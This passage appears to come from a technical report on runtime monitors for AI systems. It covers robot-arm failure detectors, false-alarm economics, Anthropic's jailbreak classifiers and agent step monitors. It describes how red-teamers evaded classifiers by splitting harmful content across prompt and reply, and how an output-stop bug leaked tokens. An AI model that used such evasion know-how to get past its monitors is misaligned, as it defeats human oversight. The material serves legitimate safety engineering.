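Waymo could estimate the layer's coverage without switching it off on public roads. It could record every rejected trajectory and simulate what would have happened if the car had continued without the layer. The simulation would have to let the planner keep revising its plan, because a bad trajectory is often harmless if the planner replaces it a tenth of a second later. Suppose the layer's rejections appear to have averted 300 crashes, while 12 others happened despite it. Its coverage would be 300 out of 312, or 96 per cent. If the planner would have corrected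 itself in half of those 300 cases, the true coverage would be 150 out of 162, or 93 per cent, and the share of real hazards the layer missed would nearly double.

The false-alarm rate is equally important, and Waymo has not published that either. If a layer checks ten trajectories a second and wrongly rejects one safe trajectory in a million, that is about one false alarm every 28 hours of driving. Passengers might never notice if the car follows another trajectory instead. But if each rejection makes the car stop in traffic, a fleet of 3,000 cars driving 12 hours a day would make about 1,300 needless stops daily. Waymo doesn't explain in either post what its cars do after a rejection.

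## Robot arms run by one network: when acting on an alarm pays

The harm a false alarm does depends on what the system does next. This is hard to measure on a road, because nobody can replay the same moment without the alarm. Researchers can save the state of a simulated robot arm at any moment, then compare what happens if the arm carries on, tries to recover or starts again.

The networks in these experiments are vision-language-action models. Developers build them by taking a model trained on images and text from the web and training it further to output robot movements (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*). The resulting model receives camera images, a written instruction and usually the arm's position. It outputs a short sequence of movements, often called a chunk, and then processes new camera images.

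### Which observation points remain

When one network does everything, a monitor has no modules to compare, but it can still read the images, the hidden layers, the proposed movements or the arm's actual position. If the network outputs movements in chunks, the monitor can examine several of them before the arm makes them. In some designs, one model also writes a subtask or draws a path for a second model to follow, which gives the monitor an intermediate result to check.

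*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors at three of these points on π0.5, a widely used model, in 600 simulated episodes. Each figure below is the chance that a failed episode gets a higher alarm score than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Observation point | What the monitor looks for | All tasks | Tasks absent from its training |
|---|---|---|---|
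| Input | Unfamiliar images (better of two) | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Internal values | Unfamiliar values | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Internal values | Signs of failure, learned from failed episodes | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Internal values | Slow progress | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Output | Uncertainty in the proposed movements | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The monitors that measure unfamiliarity did well until the task changed, regardless of where they took their data from. A new task is unfamiliar, so it raises their scores whether or not the arm is succeeding. The property a monitor measured therefore mattered at least as much as the source of its data.

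The researchers designed the slow-progress monitor themselves. It estimates how much of the task remains from a simple weighted sum of internal values, and it needs only successful demonstrations for training. If demonstrations last 100 steps on average, 40 per cent of the task should remain at step 60. If the monitor estimates that 70 per cent remains, the arm is behind and the alarm score is 0.3.

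The monitor's alarms often came late. With a threshold that gave false alarms on 5 per cent of successful episodes, it had flagged 19 per cent of failures by halfway through the episode and 64 per cent by the end. The results on a real arm were less stable. When scored moment by moment on pouring coffee beans, the monitor got 0.26 if its training included that task and 0.84 if it didn't. The lower score on a task it had trained on is hard to explain unless chance played a large part, which is plausible with only 20 test episodes per task.

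### Replaying the same moment

None of these scores shows whether anyone should act on the alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RESCUE* with π0.5 and another model, OpenVLA-OFT. They ran 1,562 simulated episodes, of which 262 failed, and saved the complete state of the simulator and the model every 8 or 10 steps. They then ran 128,340 continuations from these saved states.

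Some continuations let the model carry on with small random disturbances to its movements. Others first ran a fixed recovery script, in which the arm freezes, lowers and releases any object it is gripping, backs away and returns control to the model. The third option, stopping and restarting the task, needed no simulation because the researchers could use the original episodes to calculate the penalty for restarting.

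All costs are measured in resets, with time weighted so that a typical successful episode has a cost of 0.1. In the main tests, each model attempted 481 versions of the tasks with changes such as different lighting or camera positions.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

Suppose every alarm stops the arm and restarts the task. The monitor saves more than it costs only if its false-alarm rate is below

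f* = [p / (1 − p)] × [d × c × (T − t)] / (F + C)

These are the values for OpenVLA-OFT with the simplest monitor, which raises an alarm when the arm has hardly moved for a while:

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of episodes that fail without a monitor | 13.7% |
| d | Share of those failures that the monitor catches | 87.9% |
| c | Cost of one step | 0.00103 |
| T | Step at which a failed episode runs out of time | 220 |
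| t | Average step at which the monitor catches a failure | 133 |
| F | Cost of an unnecessary reset, minus the steps it cuts short | 0.944 |
| C | Average cost of completing the task from a new start | 0.297 |

The term p / (1 − p) is the number of failures per success. It appears because the monitor can save time only on failures and can raise false alarms only on successes.

The next part, d × c × (T − t), is the average saving per failure. It is small because a failed episode needs a reset anyway, so an alarm at step 133 saves only the remaining 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 of a reset.

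A false alarm adds F + C, the equivalent of 1.24 resets. The arm would have finished the task, but now someone has to reset the scene and the model has to try again, perhaps more than once. One false alarm therefore cancels the savings from about 14 caught failures.

In 1,000 episodes, about 137 fail and 863 succeed. The monitor catches about 121 of the failures, which saves 10.8 resets. That saving offsets just under nine false alarms, or 1.01 per cent of the successes. The actual false-alarm rate was 7.25 per cent, which is about 63 false alarms and a loss of 78 resets. Using the monitor raised the average cost of a completed task by 28 per cent, from 0.297 to 0.381.

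Better detection would not help much. A detector that recognised every failure at the first step would save 220 steps each time, but it would still lose time overall if it raised false alarms on more than 2.8 to 3.3 per cent of successes. For π0.5, which failed less often, the limit was 2.0 to 2.4 per cent. The researchers had set the monitors' thresholds to aim for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, so a monitor could have met that target and still wasted time.

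The formula also shows why monitoring gets harder to justify as the model improves. If OpenVLA-OFT failed on 1 per cent of episodes and everything else stayed the same, the perfect detector's limit would fall to about 0.2 per cent. The runway monitors' availability cost counted the correct outputs they rejected, and here each such rejection also carries a penalty.

### The monitors compared

No monitor reduced the effort of running either model in the main tests. The table shows the extra effort per completed task, measured in resets, compared with never intervening. The π0.5 figure in the first row is calculated from the published inputs.

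| Observation point | What triggers the alarm | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System state | The arm has hardly moved for a while | 0.084 | 0.085 |
| Output | Jerky movements | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| Output | Disagreement among eight proposed movements | – | 0.024 |
| Internal values | A learned failure score | 0.499 | – |
| None | Step 168 has arrived | 0.004 | – |

The monitor that tracks the arm's progress usually raised its alarm late. The monitor that measures disagreement among proposed movements raised false alarms on only 2.3 per cent of successful attempts, but it didn't save enough time on failed ones to make up for them.

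The monitor of internal values ranked failures well, but its threshold didn't suit the test episodes, and it raised false alarms on 26.5 per cent of the successful ones. It faced a harder test than the simpler monitors, because only its test tasks were missing from the training data, so its poor result is weak evidence against monitoring internal values.

The last row shows a timer that uses no data from the robot. It did about as well as never intervening, because most successful episodes had finished by step 168.

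Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues scored 15 combinations of monitor and test setting on five common measures of detection accuracy and timing. The measures favoured the monitor in 61 of the 75 verdicts. But when the researchers compared costs and allowed for chance, they could not show that any combination cost less than never intervening.

Part of the explanation is that every failed episode ran to the 220-step limit. Step count alone can therefore separate failures from successes perfectly once the episodes are over, but this is useless for stopping them early. When the researchers scored only the early part of each episode, the progress monitor's score fell from 0.979 to 0.637. Bhardwaj and colleagues' slow-progress monitor may benefit from the same effect, since its alarm score tends to rise with elapsed time.

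Acting on alarms appeared to help in some cases when failures were common. The researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by disturbing its movements, and using the monitor of internal values then did better than never intervening in three of six tests. The largest improvement was 0.043 resets per task, in a setting where 34 per cent of episodes failed. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports a similar pattern in software agents, where interventions did most harm when agents already succeeded often.

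### A different fallback changes the value of an alarm

Restarting discards the arm's progress, so a fallback that rescues the current attempt could be much more useful. The researchers call a failed episode recoverable if, from at least one saved state, the arm had an estimated 50 per cent or better chance of finishing in the time left.

OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times in the main tests. Only 14 of these failures could be recovered by letting the model continue, with the small disturbances sometimes helping it recover. Adding the recovery script as a second option raised the total to 34. Neither option could recover the other 32 from any saved state, so even a perfectly timed alarm could only have saved time in those runs.

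Timing was a problem for the recoverable failures too. The script was last likely to work at step 64 in the median case, while the progress monitor raised its alarm at step 133 on average. But a random alarm would also have come too late in about 73 per cent of recoverable cases, so late alarms alone don't show that a monitor is bad at timing.

With the same monitors, starting the recovery script after each alarm instead of a full restart cut their extra cost by a factor of between 3 and 13. In the main tests, however, no monitor had a clearly lower cost than never intervening. When the researchers chose the thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and fallback had a threshold so high that the monitor never raised an alarm in the final test.

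Using the script could also be worse than letting the model continue. In the most heavily disturbed version of OpenVLA-OFT, continuing could recover 51 of 87 failures, but the script could recover only 41. A designer therefore has to test the fallback on the model it will be used with. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tried only one fixed script, and a learned recovery method might do better.

### Two calibrated monitors, one uncalibrated alarm

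With a limit of 1 to 3 per cent, developers need tight control over false alarms, and combining monitors makes this harder. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector that scores the current camera image with a predictor that estimates where the next movements will lead. The predictor can raise an alarm before a bad movement begins. Either monitor can trigger the alarm alone.

Developers usually set such a threshold using successful episodes, choosing it so that about a target share, α, of them would cross it at some point. If future episodes resemble the ones used for calibration, some versions of this method guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most α. But the guarantee applies to each monitor separately. If two monitors are each calibrated at α and either can raise an alarm, their combined false-alarm rate is only guaranteed to be at most 2α.

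The counts from one test at α = 15 per cent show how much this can matter:

| Alarm raised by | OpenVLA: failures caught, of 75 | OpenVLA: false alarms, of 75 | π0: failures caught, of 60 | π0: false alarms, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 45 | 14 | 47 | 2 |
| Predictor | 58 | 13 | 42 | 2 |
| Either | 62 | 21 | 51 | 3 |
| Both | 41 | 6 | 38 | 1 |

For OpenVLA, the combined monitor raised false alarms on 28 per cent of successful runs, nearly twice the 15 per cent target. Each monitor's own rate was also slightly above the target, because Liu and colleagues used a version of the method without a strict guarantee. For π0, the combined rate was 3 per cent, so 2α can be far above the actual rate.

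The detector and predictor also tended to miss the same failures. They both missed the same 13 of OpenVLA's 75 failures, compared with about 7 expected if their misses were independent.

A developer can restore the guarantee by calibrating each monitor at α/2, or by calibrating the combined alarm as if it came from one monitor. For a single alarm, a strict guarantee of 10 per cent requires at least nine successful episodes, and by the same rule 1 per cent requires at least 99. Splitting that 1 per cent between two monitors raises the minimum to 199. The calibration sets in this study had between 20 and 50 successful episodes.

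Liu and colleagues also ran their monitor on a real two-armed robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm) was between 71 and 90 per cent. But the robot carried on after every alarm, so the tests don't show whether acting on the alarms would have helped.

### Monitors that keep learning after deployment

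An alarm threshold that is right on the first day can be wrong a month later if the lighting changes, someone bumps the camera or the developers retrain the model. Retraining the simulated driver reduced its monitor's coverage, and a robot's monitor has the same problem. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) tried to solve it in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* with a monitor that learns from the outcome of every episode.

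The monitor reads the model's internal values. After each episode, it recalculates only the weights in its last layer, keeping them close to their original values until it has seen enough outcomes. This takes little computing power. On a small onboard computer, the monitor needed about 2 milliseconds each time the model chose its next movements.

The alarm threshold changes only after successes, since only a success can reveal a false alarm. With a target false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the threshold rises by 0.045 after a success with a false alarm and falls by 0.005 after a success without one. These changes balance when one in ten successes has a false alarm.

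The researchers replayed 434 recorded episodes from real arms running four models, with sudden switches to another task or version of the model. After a switch, a monitor that had stopped learning ranked a failure above a success 54 per cent of the time, close to guessing, while one that kept learning did so 66 per cent of the time. The learning monitor had no advantage in the first ten episodes after a switch, so it offers little protection just after an update.

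Learning also lowered the monitor's score when nothing had changed. Before any switch, the learning monitor scored 56 per cent on the real episodes and the fixed one scored 62 per cent.

In simulation, the false-alarm rate stayed between 8 and 9 per cent overall, but it rose to between 19 and 37 per cent when the lighting and the objects changed together. The model failed on 45 to 78 per cent of episodes under those conditions, which left few successes for correcting the threshold (about 14 in a block of 60 episodes at a failure rate of 77 per cent). The rule guarantees only the long-run average rate, so it allows such bad periods. There are no comparable figures for the real arms, because five calibration episodes per stream were too few to set a 10 per cent threshold.

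If an alarm stops the arm, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded, so no alarm can be recorded as false. Only successes without alarms then adjust the threshold, and each one lowers it. The monitor would become more and more sensitive until it stopped the arm on nearly every attempt.

Jadhav and colleagues tested part of this. They hid from the last layer the outcomes of about half the episodes with alarms, and the ranking changed little. The threshold still received every outcome, so the runaway effect remains untested. Letting some episodes continue after an alarm would supply the missing outcomes, but this is acceptable only if failures are harmless.

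### When a failure can injure someone

All 262 failures in the *RESCUE* experiments were simulator timeouts, which wasted some time but damaged nothing. Resets did no harm either. *RESCUE* used chosen costs instead of measuring them on a real robot. Raising the cost of time up to fivefold didn't change the result for the progress monitor on OpenVLA-OFT, but the basic cost model stayed the same throughout.

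Even modest damage would change the calculation if every failure caused it and catching the failure prevented it. With the figures for OpenVLA-OFT, the progress monitor would break even at its actual false-alarm rate of 7.25 per cent if the damage from each failure were equivalent to about 0.6 resets. But the alarm would have to come before the damage, and the average alarm comes at step 133, which may well be too late to prevent a glass from being dropped and broken.

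If a failure can injure someone, a developer can't reasonably decide by counting resets. Many more false alarms become acceptable, but a monitor that misses 12 per cent of failures is far from adequate as the main protection. It may also detect failed tasks rather than unsafe behaviour. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that completing a task doesn't establish that the robot was safe. An arm could hit someone's hand and still stack the plates, and a monitor trained on task outcomes would have learned to count that as a success.

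Protecting people therefore requires a system-level monitor that doesn't depend on the network. Standards for industrial robots require force limits, speed monitoring and reliable safety stops (*Vision-Language-Action Safety*, 2026). The 2025 edition of the main standard, ISO 10218, also sets minimum reliability levels for these functions, with stricter levels for Class II robots than for Class I (*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, 2026).

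A light curtain is a typical example. It stops the robot whenever anything interrupts its beams, so it works without any assessment of what the robot is doing. It should stop the robot every time, even if most interruptions are harmless. The designer can reduce unnecessary stops by placing the curtain where people seldom cross it by accident. A learned monitor can run alongside it to save time or materials, and the break-even calculation still applies to that monitor.

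Stopping must also be safe. A fixed arm usually stops harmlessly when it loses power, but a walking humanoid falls over. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a work cell in which a light curtain triggers a command for a humanoid to stop and stand still. Established methods can certify the curtain and the safety controller that sends the command, but not yet the robot's response, because the robot can stand still only while its balancing software keeps working.

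## Language-model services and agents: checks on calls, steps and whole tasks

Whether a reply from a large language model is harmful depends on its meaning, which no sensor can detect, so the monitor usually has to be a learned model too. By contrast, a light curtain can protect people from a robot arm because a beam of light can detect a hand.

The simplest case is a single call, in which a user sends a prompt and the model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Anthropic has published two reports on monitors that guard its Claude models against jailbreaks in such calls. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to extract information that the model should withhold, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

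### Separate checks on the prompt and the reply

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, put one monitor on the model's input and another on its output. Both monitors are language models, trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. The output monitor updates its score after every token, so the system can show a reply as it is generated and stop it partway through.

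The researchers measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts from people they had paid to attack the system. With only the model's own safety training, about 14 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Adding the input monitor reduced this to 2 per cent, and then adding the output monitor reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The output monitor stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the first two layers.

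But this prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product. A later version, restricted to chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. That increase in refusals is a rough estimate, because it represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. With the prototype's wider list of topics, the improved method refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic.

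One apparent success for the attackers came from a programming error rather than a failure of either monitor. The output monitor correctly flagged the reply, but the error let the user receive up to 128 more tokens. In Simplex terms, the switch failed, so developers need to test the switch as well as the monitor.

### One check on the whole exchange

The reply "use the second one, but double the amount" could be about a cake or something dangerous, and an output monitor that doesn't receive the prompt can't distinguish the two. Attackers exploited this by disguising content so that neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful by itself.

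Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two monitors with an "exchange classifier". It checks the prompt first, then keeps checking the growing reply together with the prompt. The researchers went on to build two cheaper versions and compared all four systems:

| Monitoring system | Relative computing cost | Refusals in production | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts |
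|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Check on internal values, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

A serious weakness is an attack method that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the separate classifiers, but it refused about half as many queries and had about half the rate of serious weaknesses.

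The difference in refusals is more convincing than the difference in weaknesses, which depends on very few cases. If the first two systems were equally strong, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 weaknesses about a quarter of the time. The researchers also changed the test questions and the payments between rounds. Attackers outside the paid programme later found methods that worked across all the questions on the third system, using considerable effort and automated tools.

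Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the earlier report. This comparison overstates the benefit of the new placement. Their own version of the old placement had a rate of only 0.073 per cent, so most of the drop must have other causes, such as different thresholds. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two before it.

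### Passing doubtful cases to a larger classifier

The third and fourth systems save money by running the expensive classifier only on exchanges that a cheaper check finds suspicious. The cost per exchange is

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first check, c₂ is the cost of the second, and e is the share of exchanges that the first check passes on. In the third system, the first classifier costs about a third as much as the second and passes on about 10 per cent of traffic. Setting c₂ to 1 gives a total of about 0.43, over three-quarters of which pays for the first check.

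The fourth system reduces computation further by using a probe as the first check. The probe is a weighted sum of internal values that the guarded model already computes. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. With c₁ close to zero and 5.5 per cent of traffic passed on, the total falls to about 0.055, an eighth of its previous value. The published figures show the same eightfold reduction.

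In this arrangement, a false alarm from the probe leads only to a second check, whereas a false alarm from the robot arm's monitor was worse than a full reset. The probe can therefore be far more sensitive than a monitor that refuses queries by itself. The probe passes on 5.5 per cent of exchanges, and the system refuses fewer than one in a hundred of those. If every alarm from the probe led to a refusal, the service would refuse 110 times as many queries.

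However, the larger classifier processes only the exchanges that the probe flags, so it can't catch harmful ones that the probe misses. If the probe flags 95 per cent of harmful exchanges and the classifier catches 90 per cent of those, together they catch 85.5 per cent. A perfect classifier would raise that only to 95 per cent.

For the exchanges the probe passes on, the final decision combines its score, weighted 0.55, with the classifier's, weighted 0.45. In tests on about 7,000 recorded attacks, a probe combined with a separate classifier stopped more attacks than two separate classifiers did. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other, although all three had learned from the same kind of data. So reading from a different observation point can provide some of the independence that a car gets from a different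 sensor. The researchers chose the weights using the same test data, which biases the result upward, but equal weights did nearly as well.

The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did. As with other monitors of internal values, developers must also refit it for each new model, whereas they can keep a separate classifier once they have measured its coverage again.

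*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a two-threshold variant for Google's models. The probe decides alone when its score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and a more expensive language model handles the cases in between. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to the language model, which raises the cost but leaves fewer cases where the probe could refuse a harmless query without a second check.

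Both of Anthropic's designs check a reply repeatedly during generation, and one high score is enough to stop it. The probe therefore has 1,000 chances to raise a false alarm in a 1,000-token reply. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the score over neighbouring tokens, so a single odd word rarely triggers an alarm.

### Fifty steps, fifty chances of a false alarm

An agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. At each step it chooses an action, such as searching a database or calling a payment program, then uses the result to choose the next one. Tools are the programs it calls.

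Suppose a monitor checks every step of a task and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of sound steps. If the false alarms are independent, it interrupts 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5 per cent, of sound 50-step tasks. To keep that figure at 5 per cent, the false-alarm rate per step has to be about 0.1 per cent. Longer tasks need an even lower rate, because at 0.1 per cent the monitor still interrupts 39 per cent of sound 500-step tasks.

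False alarms within a task are often related, because a monitor that wrongly flags an unusual but legitimate document may do so every time the agent opens it. If tasks have 50 steps and the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent per step, the share of interrupted tasks could be anywhere from 1 per cent, if all the false alarms fall in the same few tasks, to 50 per cent, if no task has more than one. Developers therefore have to count interrupted tasks directly, using records of complete tasks.

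*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested language models as monitors that checked written chains of reasoning one step at a time. An objection to any step counted as an alarm for the whole chain. The best monitor, Claude Fable 5, raised false alarms on 3.3 per cent of sound chains, and the worst, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 82.2 per cent. If each chain had 20 steps and the alarms were independent, those rates would correspond to about 0.2 and 8 per cent per step. A developer who tested the weaker monitor only on single steps might have considered it usable.

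The step-by-step monitors also did worse overall than monitors that could read the whole chain, including its conclusion. But they also couldn't see later steps, read the text in pieces and had to make many decisions, so the gap doesn't measure how much performance is lost by monitoring in real time. It still suggests that tests on finished records can make a monitor look better than it will be in operation.

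One remedy is to add up small deviations across steps instead of judging each step separately. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) does this with a monitor that learns from successful runs to predict the next step. The monitor scores how far the actual step differs from the prediction, subtracts a fixed allowance, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero.

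In an invented example, normal steps score about 1, the allowance is 1.2 and the alarm threshold is 4. An agent that slowly drifts off course might score 1.7 at every step. A monitor that reacts only to single scores above 3 would never raise an alarm, but the running total grows by 0.5 a step and passes 4 on the ninth. A single odd step with a score of 3.5 adds 2.3, which normal steps then gradually remove. The design in the paper keeps separate totals for the meaning of the agent's text, the model's uncertainty and the type of action, and bases the alarm on the largest total. Averaging them could hide a problem that affects only one.

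Developers can also set the threshold for whole tasks, as they do for robot arms, so that only 5 per cent of recorded successful tasks would ever cross it. The number of steps then no longer matters, provided future tasks are similar and about as long. *Learn then Bet* (2026) trains the monitor's rule on complete tasks, but in operation the rule uses only the steps taken so far. The method gives mathematical limits on both false alarms and missed failures, and needs no separate set of tasks for calibration.

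### Limits that no single step reveals

Some rules apply to the task as a whole. Suppose a company lets an agent spend up to £1,000 on a task, and the agent pays one supplier £600 and another £700. The total of £1,300 exceeds the limit, but each payment is within it, so a monitor that examines each call separately will approve both, however accurate it is.

The remedy is a monitor with a memory. It approves a payment only if

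amount already spent + new payment ≤ £1,000

so it lets the first payment through and blocks the second before any money moves. A monitor for a whole-task rule doesn't have to wait for the end of the task. It can act at each step, as long as it has a record of the earlier ones.

The spending check belongs in the payment program, which every payment has to pass through. If two agents share the task and each has its own monitor instead, one can spend £600 and the other £700 without either monitor recording a total above the limit. The payment program must also update the total before it considers the next request, or it could approve two simultaneous payments that together exceed the limit. The check doesn't need machine learning, so engineers could use ordinary methods to verify that it works whatever the agents do.

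If a rule requires something to happen, the monitor can check for a violation only when the agent declares the task finished, or at a deadline. For example, if every trip needs a return ticket, a missing ticket isn't a violation while the agent is still booking.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies established methods for checking rules over sequences of events. One rule is that an irreversible action on any object requires earlier approval for that same object. Approval to delete one folder, for example, wouldn't permit the agent to delete another. The study replays recorded agent runs, so the comparison is fair because every monitor receives the same behaviour. But a recorded agent can't respond to being blocked, so a replay can't show whether the agent would have asked for approval or looked for a way round the rule. Checking the approval rule also requires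 a log that records approvals.

Writing the right rule is harder than checking whether a run follows it. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares a program that checks eight rules over an agent's whole run with language models that assess the agent's work. The rules cover things like the order of actions and the amounts involved. The researchers afterwards tried an extra rule that required a fixed sequence of actions. It caught all 50 cases in which they had made an agent use the wrong tool, with no false alarms on clean runs. But it also flagged 27 of 47 other agent runs that had passed the original eight rules. Many of those agents may have found another sequence that worked.

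The same study included a judge that read only the agent's final reply. If an agent refunds the wrong customer and then reports that it has issued the refund, the reply looks the same as a correct one. No judge that reads only the reply can catch this error, however good it is, because the reply doesn't show which customer received the refund.

### Going back one step may not be enough

An agent can often recover from an alarm more easily than a robot arm, because software can restore an earlier state. *TrajAD* (2026) proposes a monitor that stops the agent as soon as a step looks wrong, returns it to the previous step and lets it try again. In a 50-step task with an error at step 30, this saves 29 steps compared with starting over. A false alarm only makes the agent repeat a step, so a higher rate of false alarms is tolerable.

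This works only if the alarm comes promptly and the step can be undone, for example by restoring a file. A sensible design would therefore check irreversible actions, such as sending an email, before they happen, and use retries, which take fewer resources, for the rest.

Alarms may seldom come soon after the original fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed multi-agent runs. The original faults usually occurred early, often before the step that human reviewers had marked as decisive. Many were wrong decisions or invented facts about the state of the task. If an agent wrongly records at step 5 that a customer has paid, and the error is noticed at step 30, going back to step 29 leaves the false record in place. The study finds that restoring recent states would have helped in few of the runs.

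In most of the runs, the record already contained evidence of a problem, but no agent used it. Agents detected a problem in about a third of the runs but didn't remove the original fault in any of them. The study favours controls that reread ignored evidence, settle the requirements before work starts and check the agents' beliefs against the actual files or databases. The last is most like a system-level monitor because it uses a source the agents didn't write. AI tools helped to label the faults. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often such controls would interrupt sound work.

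### One stale data feed in five layers

The agent and its model are only part of a working service. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, divide such a service into five layers:

- The preprocessing layer collects data and prepares it for the model.
- The inference layer runs the model and produces its output.
- The agent layer plans the steps and calls the tools.
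- The serving infrastructure consists of the computers, networks and storage.
- The application layer is where people or other software use the results.

A fault in one layer can first become visible in another. Suppose an online shop's agent answers questions about stock and places orders. Its stock data normally updates every five minutes, but at 2 a.m. the feed stops and the agent keeps using the last figures it received.

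| Layer | A typical check | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Age of the newest record | Alarm at 2.15 a.m., if the limit is 15 minutes |
| Inference | Whether the reply agrees with the stock data | No alarm, because the reply matches the old figures |
| Agent | Failed tool calls and repeated steps | Alarm in the morning, when orders for sold-out items start to fail |
| Serving infrastructure | Crashed programs, errors and slow responses | Alarm soon after 2 a.m. if one of the shop's own programs crashed, otherwise none |
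| Application | Cancelled orders and complaints | Alarm hours or days later |

The check on the data's age will usually catch this fault first. If one of the shop's own programs has crashed, an infrastructure monitor could catch it even sooner. Other preprocessing checks wouldn't help much, because yesterday's stock figures have the right format and look like any other day's. The monitor on the model wouldn't help either, because the model is correctly repeating what it was given.

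The agent layer raises an alarm only if the ordering tool uses live stock figures. If the tool uses the same stale feed, the orders go through and the mistake shows up in the warehouse. The same problem arose when the camera and lidar networks both missed the deer, since comparing two components does not reveal an error they share.

The earliest alarm is also the least informative about harm. Stock figures that are 20 minutes old may not matter for garden furniture at 2 a.m. A wave of cancelled orders does matter, but an alarm at that point is too late for the customers affected. A shop could use the early alarm to trigger a mild fallback, in which the agent tells customers that it can't confirm availability, and use the later ones to decide how urgently the feed needs fixing.

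### Most monitoring covers the model

Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources on monitoring in production, 37 of them academic and 57 "grey" literature such as company websites and preprints. The inference layer received the most attention, but in the shop example nothing looks wrong at that layer. Preprocessing came second, but mainly in work on older kinds of machine learning, so a team that builds an agent from current guides and products could easily leave out the check on the age of its data.

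None of the 94 sources covered all five layers, so none covered every layer of an agent system. Only eight covered four layers. Some of those eight may cover everything their systems contain, because a conventional prediction service has no agent layer and so has at most four layers to cover.

Monitoring only individual components would still leave a gap. Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, sorted 80 groups of quality requirements by where engineers can test them. They judged that 44 could be tested on the learned component, but 10 only on the complete system. They also note that a developer can't tell from the learned component alone whether a product can share computers with other software without harming it. Their study concerns testing before release, but the same limit applies to a monitor that can observe only one component.

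Finding the cause of a problem was the most common difficulty in Naveed and colleagues' sources, appearing in 31 of the 94, but few contained much help with it. Software usually raises the alarm, but a person then has to search through logs to find the cause. In Apollo, several modules estimated the same obstacles, so consistency tests between modules helped to locate faults. A web service seldom has that kind of duplication, so its engineers need other evidence.

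### Connecting an alarm to its cause

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to use such evidence, which the paper calls context. Context includes anything beyond the model's inputs, its predictions and the correct answers. The paper's running example is an online shop that predicts which customers are about to leave and sends them discounts.

The same statistical alarm can have different causes that require conflicting responses. If a monitor shows younger customers visiting fewer pages, for example, there are at least three possible explanations. An advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily changed the mix of visitors, which is harmless. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger customers behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or the data may be stale or damaged, and retraining would train the model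 on the errors.

Leest and colleagues work through a similar case in which the number of discount offers rises by 22 per cent in a week. The engineers narrow down the cause in this order:

1. They check the model's age. It finished retraining four days ago, so an outdated model is unlikely.
2. They find that the model's inputs show lower customer activity, which would explain the extra offers.
3. They look for outside causes. Customers' ages haven't changed and there was no public holiday. The drop affects every group of customers, whereas a competitor's campaign would probably affect only some.
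4. They follow the activity figure back to the table of website visits that it comes from.
5. They find a message from another team about a software update. The update records the length of each visit in a new field and leaves the old field empty for about 35 per cent of events. The shop's program discards visits with an empty field.
6. They rerun the calculation on data from before the update, and the number of offers returns to normal.

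The final step matters because the first five only show that the update is a plausible cause. The example is invented, and everything the engineers need is available, so it doesn't show how often this method works or how much time it saves. It does show what they have to record in advance. Without the link from the activity figure to its source table, they couldn't have got past the third step.

A better-placed monitor would also have made most of the search unnecessary. The first alarm came from monitoring the number of offers, at the end of the chain. A check for empty fields in the table of visits would probably have raised an alarm on the day of the update and identified the faulty field.

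Such evidence was rare in the research that Leest and colleagues surveyed. Of their 94 studies (a different set from Naveed and colleagues' 94 sources), five used measurements of the data pipeline's condition, such as the age of its data. Four used notices of changes from upstream teams or code, and three traced data back to its source. The survey covers only peer-reviewed work published up to 2024, so it omits most of the recent commercial tools.

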